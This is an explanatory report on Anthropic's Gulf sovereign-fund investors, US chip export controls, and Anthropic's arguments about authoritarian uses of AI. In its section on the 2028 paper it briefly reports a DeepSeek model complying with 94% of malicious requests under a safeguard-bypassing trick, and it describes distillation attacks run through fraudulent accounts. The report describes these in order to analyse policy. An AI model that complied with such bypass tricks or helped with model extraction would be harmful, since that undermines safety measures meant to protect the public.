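# Anthropic's Gulf state investors and its campaign for chip export controls

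## What are Gulf sovereign funds and chip export controls?

Anthropic is the US company that makes the AI model Claude. It campaigns for strict limits on exports of advanced AI chips and warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to repress their own people and gain power over other countries. Since 2025 it has also sold shares to investment funds owned by two authoritarian states, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and the UAE is trying to buy very large numbers of the same chips. This gives Anthropic a reason to go easy on governments it might otherwise criticise. The strength of that reason depends on who the investors are, what they received for their money and what US law lets them buy.

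Anthropic competes with firms such as OpenAI and xAI to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training these models and running them for customers takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and data centres, and a developer has to commit to much of it before knowing what the next model will earn. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put the company's spending on compute at $1.25 billion a month or more, at least $15 billion a year, and quoted an investor who described "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. Anthropic's September 2025 funding round raised $13 billion, as Darasha reported for the news site Zawya. Without any revenue, that sum would pay for a little over ten months of compute at the 2026 rate. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than expected, but growth of this kind still requires investors who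 can put in billions of dollars and do so again the next year, several of whom are in the Gulf.

### The funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Gulf funds get their money mostly from oil and gas, and they usually invest it in shares, property and companies that will still produce income when oil does not. Gulf governments also hope to build AI industries at home. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the UAE wants AI to contribute 40% of its GDP by 2031 and Saudi Arabia wants 12% by the end of the decade. A stake in an AI developer can therefore serve a Gulf government's industrial plans as well as earn a return.

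Mubadala is the oldest of the Abu Dhabi funds covered in this report. It invests on behalf of Abu Dhabi, the largest and most oil-rich of the UAE's seven emirates, and held $385 billion in assets at the end of 2025. The National's *Mubadala's asset base grows 17% to $385bn in 2025* (2026) identifies its chairman as Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president and deputy prime minister.

MGX is much younger, and it is the Abu Dhabi investor that matters most for Anthropic. A government AI council, which the UAE's president had set up two months earlier, announced MGX in March 2024 and named Mubadala and G42 as its founding partners (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group that builds data centres and buys US chips. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and is aiming for more than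 $100 billion in assets (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet*, 2026). It closed its first fund at $49 billion in July 2026 (Sergie, *Abu Dhabi’s ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money*, 2026).

MGX is not purely a sovereign wealth fund. The $49 billion came from other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and large institutions. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, compares the firm to a global asset manager that invests alongside its Abu Dhabi backers. Some of the money behind an MGX purchase may therefore belong to a foreign pension fund, for example. This makes little difference to the question of influence, because outside investors in this type of fund normally let the manager choose the investments, and MGX, as the manager, answers to a board led by a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

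Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX, which buys shares in US AI developers, and has also been chairman of G42, which buys US chips. He is the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president. In June 2026 he led the council that reviews the results of the emirate's biggest sovereign funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026).

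Official accounts suggest that Tahnoon's post at MGX is not just ceremonial. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), a state news agency report on the October 2026 board meeting, describes him and his fellow directors reviewing MGX's part in Anthropic's latest private funding round and the growth of Anthropic's revenue. Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, also attended. The report does not record what anyone argued, but it shows that the man responsible for the UAE's national security follows the Anthropic holding himself.

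Qatar's main fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), manages more than $580 billion. Darasha lists it as an investor in three successive Anthropic funding rounds, starting in September 2025. It also has a stake in xAI.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is larger than either Mubadala or QIA, with more than $900 billion at the end of 2024. PIF's AI company, HUMAIN, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, but Semafor's June 2026 survey of Gulf stakes in the leading AI developers mentions no Saudi holding in Anthropic.

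### How the UAE and Qatar are governed

Both states can fairly be called "authoritarian", judging by the best-known index of political freedom. Freedom House, a research group in Washington, scores each country out of 40 for political rights and out of 60 for civil liberties. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the UAE 5 and 13, a total of 18 out of 100, and rates it "Not Free". Seven hereditary rulers hold ultimate executive, legislative and judicial authority, and Abu Dhabi's ruler leads in practice. The state bans political parties but holds limited elections for a purely advisory federal body.

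Qatar scores slightly higher, with 7 points for political rights and 18 for civil liberties. Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) describes a hereditary emir who holds all executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the courts. Most residents are not citizens and have no political rights. For comparison, the United States scored 81 in the same edition, its lowest score since the 100-point system began, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

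These scores are the judgements of one organisation's analysts, and a difference of a point or two means little, but a gap of more than fifty points is meaningful. It also bears on whom a sovereign fund answers to. Norway's fund answers to a parliament that voters can replace, while Mubadala and QIA answer to no such body, so it is hard for outsiders to distinguish each fund's interests from those of the ruling family.

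The UAE's online record comes closest to what Anthropic warns about. In a separate assessment, Freedom House gives the country 28 out of 100 for internet freedom. It describes long prison sentences for human rights defenders over their online posts, and surveillance and arrests of ordinary users for peaceful activity. It also says the authorities and their supporters use sophisticated technology to spread pro-government disinformation.

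### How a chip export control works

An export control is a government rule that requires a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The US controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these regulations and decides on licences. The US has been widening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models.

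The regulations identify the goods by classification number. Number 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. To sort chips by power, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 that many developers used to train their models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore roughly 15,800. When BIS revised the rules in October 2023, it set the main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of that, so the control covers the H100 and its successors. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over chips made abroad with US technology.

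Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE and Qatar are in a less restricted group, D:4, which dates from efforts to stop the spread of missile technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced chips need a licence for destinations in both groups. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence wherever it wants the chips, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Dubai.

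It can try to obtain the chips, or the use of them, through somebody else. One way is diversion, in which a trading company in a country with easy access orders servers for a local data centre and then ships them to a buyer who could not have got a licence. This is smuggling, and BIS tries to prevent it by requiring licences for places where it sees a high risk. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned buyers there. Exports to the UAE and Qatar need licences anyway because both are D:4 countries.

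The other way is remote access, in which the barred company rents time on the chips over the internet. Until recently this was legal. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore sell a Chinese developer the use of chips that no one could legally ship to China, unless the terms of the data centre's licence forbade it.

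BIS narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, which is a small fraction of what a frontier model needs. The licence requirement also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and linked sites count as one data centre. Online retailers and social media companies may still rent chips to run their recommendation systems.

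The controls are probably weakest at identifying who is really using the chips. BIS expects data centres and chip sellers to investigate who is behind a customer, but a determined customer can hide its parent company, and an inspector can't tell who is using the chips in a building by counting them. The effectiveness of the controls at a large data centre in Abu Dhabi or Doha therefore depends heavily on whether the US can trust the operator.

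### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a single global system. Its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, but relaxed the requirement for countries the US government trusted more. It also put controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them in order to copy the model.

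The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, which faced few limits. Their companies could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres in much of the rest of the world. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, whose companies could not apply for any authorisation. The middle tier included everyone else, among them the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and many democracies.

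For a middle-tier country, the rule set a national allocation of computing power equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, but some chips did not count against it. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a middle-tier company could apply for a "national" authorisation, which came with a separate allowance and required the company to meet conditions on ownership, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains. Chips that went to holders of the universal authorisation, which no Gulf company could have had, did not count against the country's allocation either. An Abu Dhabi company such as G42 could therefore have kept growing at home if it accepted US security terms, and a US cloud company with the universal authorisation could have built data centres in the UAE without using up the country's share.

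The Trump administration dropped the rule, which Anthropic had publicly supported, on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened US companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also promised a strategy of sharing AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" and, later, a replacement rule.

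The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally repealed it in the remote-access rule of November 2026, which does not bring back national allocations. The UAE and Qatar still need a licence for advanced chips, but no published ceiling limits how many they may receive. The quantity depends on what BIS will approve, and therefore largely on each government's relations with Washington.

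## What has Anthropic argued about chips and authoritarian governments?

In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first argued for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian rivals, above all China. He and the company have repeated the argument several times since, with growing urgency. They have written far less about authoritarian states friendly to the US, such as the UAE and Qatar.

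The argument has five steps:

1. Compute limits capability. A developer with more chips can train better models, run more experiments and serve more customers.
2. Very capable AI brings military power. It could find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, direct drones and speed up weapons research.
3. It also makes repression cheap. A dictator needs a great many people to watch and punish a population, and some of them may refuse. AI could do much of their work.
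4. Companies in the US and allied countries design and make nearly all the best chips, so their governments can decide who gets them.
5. Those governments should deny the chips to authoritarian rivals and use the resulting lead to set the terms on which other countries get the technology.

A government can dominate other countries militarily only if its models are better than theirs, which means having developers at or near the frontier. It can watch its own citizens just by running a good model on a large scale, even if somebody else trained that model. The fear of military dominance therefore applies mainly to China, while the fear that AI will make repression easier applies to any authoritarian state with a big enough data centre.

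### The essays of 2024 to early 2026

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the good that AI could do, for example in medicine, but in the part on government he proposes that an informal coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI. It would do this by securing the supply chain, building quickly and blocking its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, as the carrot. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* explains that he hoped this offer would persuade autocracies to stop competing and that AI would then help their citizens get around censorship. He wanted democracies to set the terms "to avoid being overpowered by authoritarians" and to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian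 countries (The Intercept, 2026).

Anthropic's competitors use similar language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, most fully in a 2024 newspaper article. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026) finds that Anthropic differs on policy because it wants tighter controls on chips, not looser ones.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training gets cheaper every year for all developers, but they spend the savings on more capable models and so keep needing more chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive in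 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but would find it much harder to move millions.

He then described two possible worlds. If China got millions of chips, both the US and China would have extremely capable AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it did not, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might keep their lead for much longer because AI can help build better AI. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he called well-enforced export controls "the most important determinant" of which world we end up in. He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China and other authoritarian countries military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

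Amodei again asked policymakers for export controls at a company event in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). QIA first bought Anthropic shares that month.

Amodei gave his fullest account of repression in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay describes what a government could do with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his term for millions of copies of a model that outperforms human experts. The Decoder lists four tools he thought autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI adviser on strategy. He thought democracies should also use AI for defence, except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

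China worried him most because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and rejected the idea that America wins if the rest of the world runs on American technology.

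### The 2028 paper

Anthropic published its most detailed statement, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, its term for the country of geniuses.

In one scenario, the US has tightened its controls and acted to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies have few foreign customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". The US can also use its lead as leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI safety and trade.

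In the other version, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state adopts them faster, including in its armed forces. Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to much of the world. They can spare older chips for these because China gets American chips through licences, smuggling or remote access.

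Anthropic puts the American lead at the time of writing at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. It then has to explain why the lead is so short, since the gap in hardware is enormous. By one estimate it cites, Huawei would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, measured in total processing performance, and 2% in 2027. Another study puts American compute at about 11 times China's if the US tightens access. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers are talented and also get American technology by three routes that the controls fail to block:

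- *Smuggling.* US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- *Overseas data centres.* The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access has since narrowed this route.
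- *Distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which lets them copy abilities without paying for the research behind them.

These cases show that the leaks exist, but not how much of China's progress depends on them. The short lead might instead mean that compute matters less than Anthropic believes. But the paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Chinese developers have good reason to want more chips either way. Anthropic gives no calculation behind the range of 12 to 24 months, so the range is better read as a goal than a forecast.

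The paper also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because developers will skip tests and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese labs are already less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go better if the US is well ahead.

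It asks US lawmakers for three things:

- tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, with more money for enforcement;
- a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and help for American labs to share information about them;
- continued support for exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic would gain commercially from all three, because Chinese labs sell cheaper models and, according to Anthropic, some of them copy Claude. The national security argument could still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence on the size of the leaks.

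### The appeals to Congress

Amodei repeated the case in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with more emphasis on alliances. He compared a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He asked the US to expand its controls and coordinate them with other democracies, and called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, then before Congress, "a good first step".

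By that summer the US was applying export controls to AI models as well as chips. Anthropic, one of the companies affected, had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in July that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They may well be right, but Anthropic's case for chip controls depends only on delaying that spread. If another country gets a dangerous capability a year or two later, democracies have that long to prepare defences and agree on rules.

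On 30 November 2026, eleven days after BIS published its remote-access rule, Amodei posted another open letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants all frontier developers regulated in five areas and that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also pressed Congress to strengthen export controls by law. A law would be harder to undo than a regulation such as the diffusion rule.

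### Other autocracies and Gulf data centres

Anthropic's first proposals directly relevant to the Gulf were about keeping chips from reaching China. In March 2025 it told the White House that countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the US before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, guard against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

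In an April 2025 submission, Anthropic suggested changes to the diffusion rule. One would have loosened it by letting middle-tier countries such as the UAE and Qatar get chips beyond the rule's basic allocation, through agreements between governments, if their data centres were secure. Anthropic also wanted to make small orders harder. The rule let a middle-tier buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit such a high limit.

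Neither proposal addresses what a Gulf government might itself do with the chips. Amodei was more worried about that in private, and the July 2025 memo refers to Anthropic's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East. His main public discussion came six months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranked the actors that might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies.

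Amodei thought that the non-democratic countries in this group posed a different and smaller risk than China. They have no companies that build frontier models, and most are less repressive. But some host very large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, and a government could seize one and use the AI inside it, though this would not enable the government to develop better models.

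In a footnote, he gave reasons for building such data centres anyway, especially if companies from democracies control them. He thought they could help democracies compete with China and posed little danger unless they were very large. On balance, he advised caution about putting very large ones in countries with weaker institutions and legal protections. He did not name these countries, but his description fits the UAE and Qatar. He also did not say how large is too large, so the advice is hard to apply to a particular project.

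The seizure scenario also leaves out an easier route to the same harm. A government that wants AI for surveillance does not need to seize a foreign company's data centre if it can buy computing time there or run its own. It would not need the newest model either. A model a year behind the frontier might be good enough to read a population's messages, although it would be a poor basis for military dominance.

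In the *2028* paper, Anthropic writes that its concerns are with "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". It says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because that regime is the most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Other autocracies appear mainly as buyers of Chinese surveillance technology, and the paper does not mention the UAE or Qatar. Critics have accused Anthropic of a double standard on this point.

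Anthropic's request for more exports of American AI is also in tension with what Amodei wrote on his own site. In May the company urged the US to lock in "trusted American infrastructure" abroad before China could supply its own. Less than a month later, Amodei criticised the common instinct to treat AI as a tool of trade policy and "diffuse our technology stack around the world". Anthropic can hold both views if it means to supply democracies and refuse China. They conflict over a friendly autocracy, because American chips in Abu Dhabi both keep Huawei out and strengthen an authoritarian government.

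In the June essay, Amodei describes a possible way to settle such cases, which is to begin the coalition with democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the US, including limits on bulk surveillance and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The UAE would probably have to change a good deal to qualify, given the surveillance and the arrests over online posts that Freedom House describes.

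What would happen to the UAE in the meantime is less clear. Amodei wants to deny the AI supply chain to everyone outside the coalition in one sentence, but only to "adversaries" in another. The UAE is not a democracy, but Washington does not regard it as an adversary. It could therefore keep buying advanced chips under the looser wording, but would get none under the stricter one until it met the coalition's standards.

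### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, attacked the May paper about two weeks after it appeared. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a church that holds its beliefs too firmly to examine them, and he challenges seven of its assumptions. He also suspects that the paper drew little criticism because many of the people best able to criticize it work for Anthropic or hope to.

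Ding's main objection is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the new paper gives 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and remembers hearing throughout that such AI was two years away. Even when it arrives, he argues, armies and economies will take a long time to absorb it. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that a regime could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years".

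Export controls look less attractive on Ding's timetable. They encourage China to build its own advanced chips and other countries to rearrange their supply chains so that the US can no longer block them. These drawbacks grow over time. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the US might face them in full and China might have caught up on chips by then.

The best short reply to Ding's article is a reader's comment that he does not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve very quickly by helping to build its successors, though Ding does consider it briefly. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. He sees this as a sign of how hard it would be to reorganise a whole economy or army around AI, but it is also a sign of how fast a small team can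 reorganise. Unlike electricity, AI can help people install it, by writing the software that connects it to existing systems. Amodei notes that by June 2026 models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so the forecast of rapid progress has held up much better than Ding's joke suggests.

Repression may also spread faster than the technologies in Ding's history. Millions of firms and households had to decide to adopt electricity, but a security ministry is a single customer with a large budget. China's already has cameras, biometric records and intercepted messages to feed into a better model. On chips, Anthropic replies that China began its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls and still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. That weakens the objection about cost for the next few years, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s.

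Ding has a stronger case against the claim that China would make better use of AI than the United States if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. He also doubts that a big American lead would make AI safer, and points out that tighter chip controls will make it harder to get China's cooperation on safety. Anthropic expects a lead to make Beijing more willing to talk, but cites no case in which export controls had that effect.

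He also objects to the choice between only two futures. American and Chinese AI are already mixed. Perplexity, an American AI search company, for example, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. 404 Media made a similar complaint about the January 2025 essay, saying that its choice between an American and a Chinese AI dystopia left out every other possibility. Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and does not claim that they cover everything. But neither scenario describes an authoritarian government running American models on American chips, as the UAE is trying to do.

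## Why did Anthropic decide in 2025 to seek Gulf money?

Anthropic first had to decide whether to accept Gulf shareholders in March 2024, when another party was selling its Anthropic shares. Anthropic refused Saudi money, but a company linked to an Abu Dhabi state fund became the largest buyer. In July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic itself would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. His reasons were mostly about competition. The Gulf had a great deal of capital, and Anthropic's rivals were already building closer ties there.

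### The FTX shares

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt the next year. Its administrators had to sell its assets to repay customers. FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale* reports that the administrators first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in June 2023, but the buyers' checks dragged on and the sale fell through. They tried again in early 2024. By then the AI boom had more than doubled the stake's value, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*.

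On 22 March 2024, CNBC cited anonymous sources in reporting that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. The Block noted that, according to one of those sources, Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The FinanceFeeds headline extends the refusal to the UAE, but the article names Mubadala as a possible buyer.

Anthropic was not the seller. Its founders took no part in the talks but had the right to reject potential investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The money would go to FTX's customers whoever bought the shares, so Anthropic lost no money by turning a bidder away. Its refusal suggests that the executives saw a risk in Saudi ownership, but it doesn't show how much money they would have given up to avoid it.

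FTX filed its list of buyers in court the same day. CoinDesk's *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* identifies the largest as ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is associated with Mubadala. ATIC agreed to pay nearly $500 million for more than 16 million shares. Funds run by Fidelity, an American asset manager, were to pay just over $44 million for almost 1.5 million shares. Both prices come to about $30 a share, so the Emirati buyer does not seem to have paid a premium. ATIC took about 56% of the shares on the list, and FTX's whole stake was about 8% of Anthropic, so ATIC bought at most about 4.5% of the company.

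Anthropic's founders could have objected to ATIC as they had to the Saudis, but there is no sign that they did. Voting rights are unlikely to explain the difference. Amodei later said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that he had given FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, non-voting shares and no board seat. If the shares stayed non-voting when FTX sold them, a Saudi fund would have had no more formal power than ATIC. In that case, Anthropic's executives must have thought that a shareholder, or at least a Saudi one, could be a national security problem even without a vote.

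In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi Arabia but accepted another Gulf state, through ATIC, as a buyer of second-hand shares. In 2025 Anthropic sought Gulf investors and would receive the money itself. News reports that year often cited the Saudi refusal to show that Anthropic had changed its mind. Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s* calls the memo "a major reversal". Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It* describes an earlier stance against money from authoritarian nations in general, which is too broad given the ATIC purchase.

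### The memo of July 2025

*Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Amodei posted the message on Slack, the company's internal chat system, on 20 July 2025. Wired magazine obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it over the following days.

By then, Anthropic's competitors were well ahead of it in the Gulf. Fortune (2026) reports that QIA, Oman's sovereign fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding had invested in xAI in December 2024. OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Emirati state backing, in January 2025. In May, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump on a tour of the region. Benzinga notes that nobody from Anthropic went.

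Amodei began by putting the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion in total by then. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March, according to The American Bazaar.

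A developer can need sums like this even when its models make money. In the same interview, which came out ten days after the memo, Amodei explained why with invented figures that he stressed were not Anthropic's. Suppose a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it loses $800 million that year. In 2025 it earns $2 billion, spends $10 billion and loses $8 billion. If the pattern continued for one more year, the company would earn $20 billion, spend $100 billion and have to find $80 billion elsewhere. Every model is profitable, yet the company needs ten times as much from investors each year, so a pool of $100 billion would appeal to somebody who expected costs to keep rising.

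He sounded much less worried about money in public. When the interviewer asked whether a company with $20 billion could compete with one that had $100 billion, he answered "basically yes", because Anthropic's staff could get more out of each dollar. Yet he had told the same staff that staying on the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. It could be harder and still be possible, and a chief executive who is raising money has reasons to sound confident. It is still unclear from the two statements how badly Anthropic needed Gulf money in particular.

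Amodei conceded that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", but said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The benefit can be very large. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that Hussain Sajwani, a private Emirati property developer, paid $50 million for some of FTX's shares in 2024 and valued them at $3 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. If ATIC paid a similar price per share and kept all its shares, they would be worth about $30 billion.

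Amodei's critics also don't need a principle as extreme as the one he rejected. Some bad people will profit from any large company, since anyone may buy its products and, once it is listed, its shares. A critic can accept that and still object when a private company, which can choose its investors, offers a stake to a ruling family's fund. The memo's answer to this narrower objection has to be that the money was worth it.

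Amodei tried to limit the harm by asking only for a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which would give the funds a return if Anthropic did well but no leverage over its decisions. He admitted that investors who might also buy into the next funding round could still gain "some soft power", or informal influence. He also worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He proposed that Anthropic find out how much it could raise without conceding anything, "then hold firm if they ask".

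The last part of the argument is that taking Gulf money differs from putting data centres in the Gulf. Amodei thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments the hardware behind AI, because they could use the technology "to gain military dominance or to gain leverage over democratic countries". If a government hosts a data centre, its police and army could seize the machines. Shares give it a claim on future profits instead, and the chips its money helps pay for can be in Indiana. The government might later be able to buy the same chips with those profits, which is a separate problem.

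Amodei had no such worry about selling Claude to customers in the region, which he called a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy. When Benzinga asked about the memo, a spokesperson said that Anthropic believed in sharing the benefits of AI and served the Middle East commercially under that policy. The statement, as Benzinga quotes it, does not mention the investors.

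Amodei predicted a "comms headache" if the decision became public, and complained that the media were always looking for hypocrisy and understood the substance poorly. Some of the coverage did get facts wrong. For example, Kurko (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Anthropic owned 8% of FTX, when FTX had owned 8% of Anthropic. But the charge of hypocrisy does not depend on such errors, and Amodei replies to it in the memo's most interesting passage.

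About six weeks after the memo, Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in its next funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

### Wanting a rule and acting without one

Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by getting ever closer to Middle Eastern governments. Nobody had managed to stop this "at the collective level", he wrote, so Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". Tangermann thinks Amodei was blaming the United States for that failure. The longer quotation in The American Bazaar does not support this reading, because the subject of the sentence is "we" and it never mentions the government.

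This passage relies on a familiar defence, that a company may want a rule that binds everyone and still do what its competitors do while no such rule exists. People accept this reasoning in other settings. For example, a rich person can campaign for higher taxes on the rich while paying only what the law requires, because one person's voluntary payment would add little to the public budget and would not change anyone else's taxes.

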